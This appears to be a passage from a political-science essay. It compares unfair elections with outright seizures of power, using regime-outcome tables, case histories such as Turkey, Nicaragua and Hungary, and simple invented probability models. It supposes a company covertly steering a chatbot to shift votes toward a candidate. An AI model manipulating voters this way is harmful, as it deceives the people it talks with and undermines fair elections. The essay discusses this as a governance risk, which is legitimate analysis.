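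There are still good reasons to treat the two differently. A quick count could expose the false total within days and show who had won, but nobody can observe the 49 percent he would have received in a fair contest. The opposition may also be able to overcome a 3-point handicap next time by recruiting more volunteers or choosing a better candidate, but neither helps much against officials who can write down any total they like.

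The president could also keep increasing the pressure until no challenger had a realistic chance. The regime would then be hegemonic, even though no one had broken a rule about who holds power. The political scientist Javier Corrales told Gultasli, in *Prof. Corrales*, that only "a fine line" separates an election that is full of irregularities but still competitive from one that is almost hopeless.

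Annulling an election can be a legitimate remedy, even though it looks like the clearest form of seizure. In 2020 Malawi's Constitutional Court annulled President Peter Mutharika's re-election because of widespread irregularities, and he lost the rerun. Romania's case was more disputed. In December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign for the leading candidate, Călin Georgescu. He called the ruling a coup, and the authorities later barred him from running again. Romanians voted again within six months, and the winner took office.

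In the invented case, the president benefits from the annulment and controls the agencies that justified it. AI also makes the agencies' claims hard to check in time. If each of the 40,000 reports took 15 minutes to review, a hundred independent officials would need about two and a half weeks. By then the president might have stayed in office past the end of his term.

The steered chatbot raises a different problem because the election looks healthy on the first two tests. The opposition won and the president left, so a scholar counting turnovers would include it. Levitsky and Way define competitive authoritarianism by incumbents' abuse of the state, but here the incumbent was the victim. Bermeo's account of backsliding does not fit either, because she describes a process led by state actors. The broader idea of AI-assisted capture includes the case because it covers small groups as well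 as incumbents.

It would be hard to decide a national election this way with the effects researchers have measured so far. If a chatbot shifted 40 percent of voters by the 1 point that Velez and colleagues estimated for hidden persuasion, its favored candidate's share would rise by 0.4 points and the margin would shift by 0.8 points. That would matter only in a very close race, unless a company found a more effective method.

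Newspaper owners have also long supported candidates, though usually in print, where readers and rivals can see it. If an owner is close to the government, Levitsky and Way count the resulting bias as part of the uneven playing field. The steered chatbot would therefore fit their category if the president had asked for its help and won. The company's instructions could be identical in both cases except for the candidate's name, and outsiders might never learn who had asked for them.

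### What happened to the 35 regimes

The best argument for keeping the category is that competitive authoritarian regimes have ended in very different ways. Levitsky and Way identified 35 such regimes in the early 1990s and followed them until 2019.

| Path from 1990 to 2019 | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Became democracies and were still democracies in 2019 | 15 | Eastern Europe: Albania, Croatia, Moldova, Romania, Slovakia, Ukraine. Caucasus: Armenia, Georgia. Americas: Dominican Republic, Guyana, Mexico, Peru. Asia: Malaysia, Taiwan. Africa: Ghana |
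| Became democracies, then returned to authoritarianism | 6 | Benin, Mali, Nicaragua, North Macedonia, Senegal, Serbia |
| Stayed competitive authoritarian throughout | 10 | Botswana, Gabon, Haiti, Kenya, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique, Tanzania, Zambia, Zimbabwe |
| Became fully authoritarian | 4 | Belarus, Cambodia, Cameroon, Russia |

Of the six that returned to authoritarianism, only Nicaragua became fully authoritarian, which brought the number that had lost competition altogether by 2019 to five of the 35. If unfair elections were just disguised seizures of power, far more of the 35 should have lost competition after a quarter of a century.

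These outcomes were not final. Georgia has since moved away from democracy, while opposition candidates have won presidential elections in Malawi, Zambia and Senegal. In Botswana, the governing party lost power in 2024 for the first time since independence. Soldiers have also taken power in seven of the 32 countries that Levitsky and Way classed as competitive authoritarian in 2019: Burkina Faso, Gabon, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Mali and Niger. Military coups are therefore still a common way for such regimes to end, and they are easy to tell apart from unfair elections.

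### How often do countries recover?

*How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) found that most presidents and prime ministers who erode democracy leave office, usually because they lose an election or reach a term limit. But the damage can remain after they leave, and estimates of how often countries recover vary widely.

V-Dem examined declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. In 46 percent of them, the country reversed course after its democracy had broken down. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary on a European Commission website, adds that only 11 percent stopped before breakdown. Most reversals came within five years of the start of the decline.

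*Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) is much less encouraging. It counts 25 countries with at least one episode of backsliding since 1990, and only four have reversed the decline. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also describes as "relatively scarce" the cases where voters replaced a leader who had badly damaged democracy with one who promised to restore it.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. V-Dem's figure covers more than a century and presumably includes countries that recovered their democracies after the Second World War. Somer and McCoy look only at recent cases, some of which are unfinished. Their figure is probably the better guide to elected leaders who weaken democracy step by step, but it is based on only a few countries.

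In Honduras, Xiomara Castro's party beat the autocratic governing party in 2021, but *Honduras's Missed Opportunity* (2026) argues that Castro's party then abandoned the approach that had won it the election. The article treats how oppositions behave once in power as an overlooked obstacle to democracy. An election can therefore pass the test of removing the governing party and still leave most of the abuses in place.

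### Why the response should differ

Opponents of an unfair government have reason to keep campaigning. Corrales told Gultasli that leaders who are concentrating power try to convince people that voting is pointless. He also said that the opposition usually wins only if many more people register and vote. Levitsky and colleagues warn that people who believe their country has reached a point of no return may stop doing what is needed to defeat an autocrat. Calling the closed market a coup could therefore help the president by making his opponents give up.

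Opponents of a seizure of power may have only days to get officials to refuse orders, judges to rule quickly and foreign governments to withhold recognition. This is easier when the seizure has a clear date. American law, for instance, restricts aid to a government after a military coup deposes an elected leader, but no similar rule applies when a president redraws electoral districts.

Cleary and Öztürk's *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* suggests that confusing an unfair election with a seizure of power can do real harm. It compares five countries where elected leaders had weakened checks on their power, and distinguishes moderate opposition, which tries to block particular changes and win the next election, from radical opposition, which tries to remove the leader by other means before then.

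| Country | Opposition's response after the leader's second victory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela under Hugo Chávez | Radical from 2002 | Leader took control |
| Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | Radical in 2008–10 and 2015–16 | Leader took control |
| Thailand under Thaksin Shinawatra | Radical in 2006 | Coup removed the leader, and autocracy followed |
| Bolivia under Evo Morales | Moderate until 2019, then radical | Leader forced out after a disputed election |
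| Ecuador under Rafael Correa | Moderate | Leader left in 2017 and democracy survived |

Turkey's generals met secretly in December 2003 to discuss the threat they saw in Erdoğan, but could not agree on what to do. They invited him to a briefing and asked what he had meant by comparing democracy to a streetcar that you leave at your stop. Most of his opponents then waited for the 2007 election, which he won. In 2008 a prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to ban his party, and the attempt failed by one vote. In 2010 Erdoğan won a referendum that let the president name most of that court's judges.

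Cleary and Öztürk argue that failed attempts to remove a leader help him rally supporters and give him an excuse to take more power. Successful attempts often damage democracy too. In the cases Bermeo studied, the people behind the coup or their favoured candidates won half of the post-coup elections that Western observers rated acceptable.

But opponents may turn radical because a leader has already become more dangerous, in which case democracy might have broken down even if they had stayed moderate. Five countries are too few to separate the two explanations. Cleary and Öztürk also acknowledge that moderation has risks, because small losses can add up until the opposition has given up democracy without a fight.

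### A border that is clear only afterwards

The main objection to the category is that people cannot tell where a country stands when they need to know. In 2020, Levitsky and Way thought Orbán's position looked secure. In August 2025, Davidson suggested on AXRP that Hungary might be the best recent example of a democracy losing its checks and balances. Eight months later, Orbán lost and conceded. Until then, nobody could be sure whether he would leave office if he lost.

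Observers have been too optimistic as well. In late 2015 Venezuela's opposition won a supermajority in the legislature, and Bermeo cited this as a sign that power "can be clawed back" while some electoral competition survives. The government then used a loyal supreme court to block the legislature, and in 2017 a new assembly of its supporters took over lawmaking. By 2019 Levitsky and Way considered Venezuela fully authoritarian.

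Sometimes the date of a seizure of power is unclear even in hindsight. In Nicaragua, a packed Supreme Court overturned the ban on re-election in 2009, and Daniel Ortega won again in 2011 in an election whose results observers could not verify. A 2014 reform allowed unlimited re-election. In 2016 the main opposition force lost its seats in the legislature, and in 2018 the government crushed a wave of protests, leaving hundreds dead. Levitsky and Way call the result a full-scale dictatorship, but historians could reasonably disagree about the year in which the opposition lost its last chance of winning power.

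According to Bermeo, slow change often lacks the "bright spark" that makes a call to action effective. Few people will march over the membership of an electoral commission. When judges or journalists protest, the government can dismiss them as special interests or defenders of a discredited old order. As a result, groups often resist only the changes that affect them and never act together.

Cleary and Öztürk partly solve the dating problem by using a stricter threshold than Levitsky and Way. They say a leader has taken over only when the damage is built into institutions, for example through an undemocratic constitution, the end of term limits or the annulment of inconvenient election results. Observers can look for some of these changes before the leader loses an election, but a stricter threshold also delays the warning.

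### When manipulation prepares a seizure

The closed market and the annulled vote could be two stages of the same presidency. A president who has filled the electoral commission with loyalists to win one election can use them to cancel the next. What matters to the opposition is therefore

**chance of taking office = chance of winning × chance that the victory stands**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opposition has a 50 percent chance of winning a fair election and a 90 percent chance that its victory would stand, which gives it a 45 percent chance of taking office. The president then puts loyalists in charge of the electoral commission and the courts. The opposition's chance of winning falls to 30 percent and the chance that a victory would stand falls to 40 percent, so its chance of taking office falls to 12 percent. Someone who looked only at the election would see the drop from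 50 to 30 percent but miss that a victory had also become much less likely to stand.

A president does not have to use this power. Orbán had spent years packing Hungary's courts and election commission, yet he accepted defeat. His opponent's large majority would have made the result hard to annul, and the prospect of losing European money might have made it harder. A president who lost by half a point, in a country less dependent on its neighbours, might have refused to accept defeat.

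Whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy is also a poor guide to which of its AI systems are dangerous, since Sania and colleagues found the same risky features in both. They add that these features do not require highly accurate or advanced AI. A democracy can therefore build a system for ordinary reasons that a later government could misuse.

### Less time to correct mistakes

Competitive authoritarianism is less permanent than a seizure of power, mainly because voters get another chance to vote the incumbent out. Cleary and Öztürk expect each successful attack on a rival institution to make the next one easier, which they call a ratchet effect. The opposition's prospects therefore depend on how much the incumbent can change before the next election.

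A simple model shows how speed could matter. Suppose the opposition starts with a 50 percent chance of winning and each change to the rules reduces its chance by a twentieth. After *n* changes,

**chance of winning = 50% × 0.95ⁿ**

| Changes between elections (invented) | Chance of winning the first election | Chance of winning the second, if it loses the first | Chance of winning at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
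| 4 | 41% | 33% | 60% |
| 20 | 18% | 6% | 23% |

If an incumbent makes four changes between elections, the opposition will probably win at least one of the next two, but it will probably win neither if the incumbent makes 20, even though each change is no worse. AI could help an incumbent make that many changes if the legislature and the courts cooperate.

Hadshar told Qureshi that checks and balances have developed over centuries "to work at human speeds" and may not keep up with AI. A court that takes eight months to hear a case is a weak check on an agency that can issue thousands of decisions overnight.

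Speed could also help the opposition, because ten years' worth of changes made in one year would be much easier to notice and might give opponents the trigger to mobilize that Bermeo finds missing from slow declines. A careful leader would probably spread out the visible changes and use AI mostly for work the public does not see.

In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar says it is unclear whether to intervene early, when events look more like a gradual erosion of checks, or late, when they look more like a power grab. Waiting provides better evidence but leaves fewer ways to act on it. Some protections do not require guessing what an incumbent intends. A legislature could require human officials from more than one party to approve any annulment of an election, and give independent experts time to check AI-generated evidence before the annulment takes effect. Legislators would be most likely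 to agree on such rules before anyone knows who will lose the next election.
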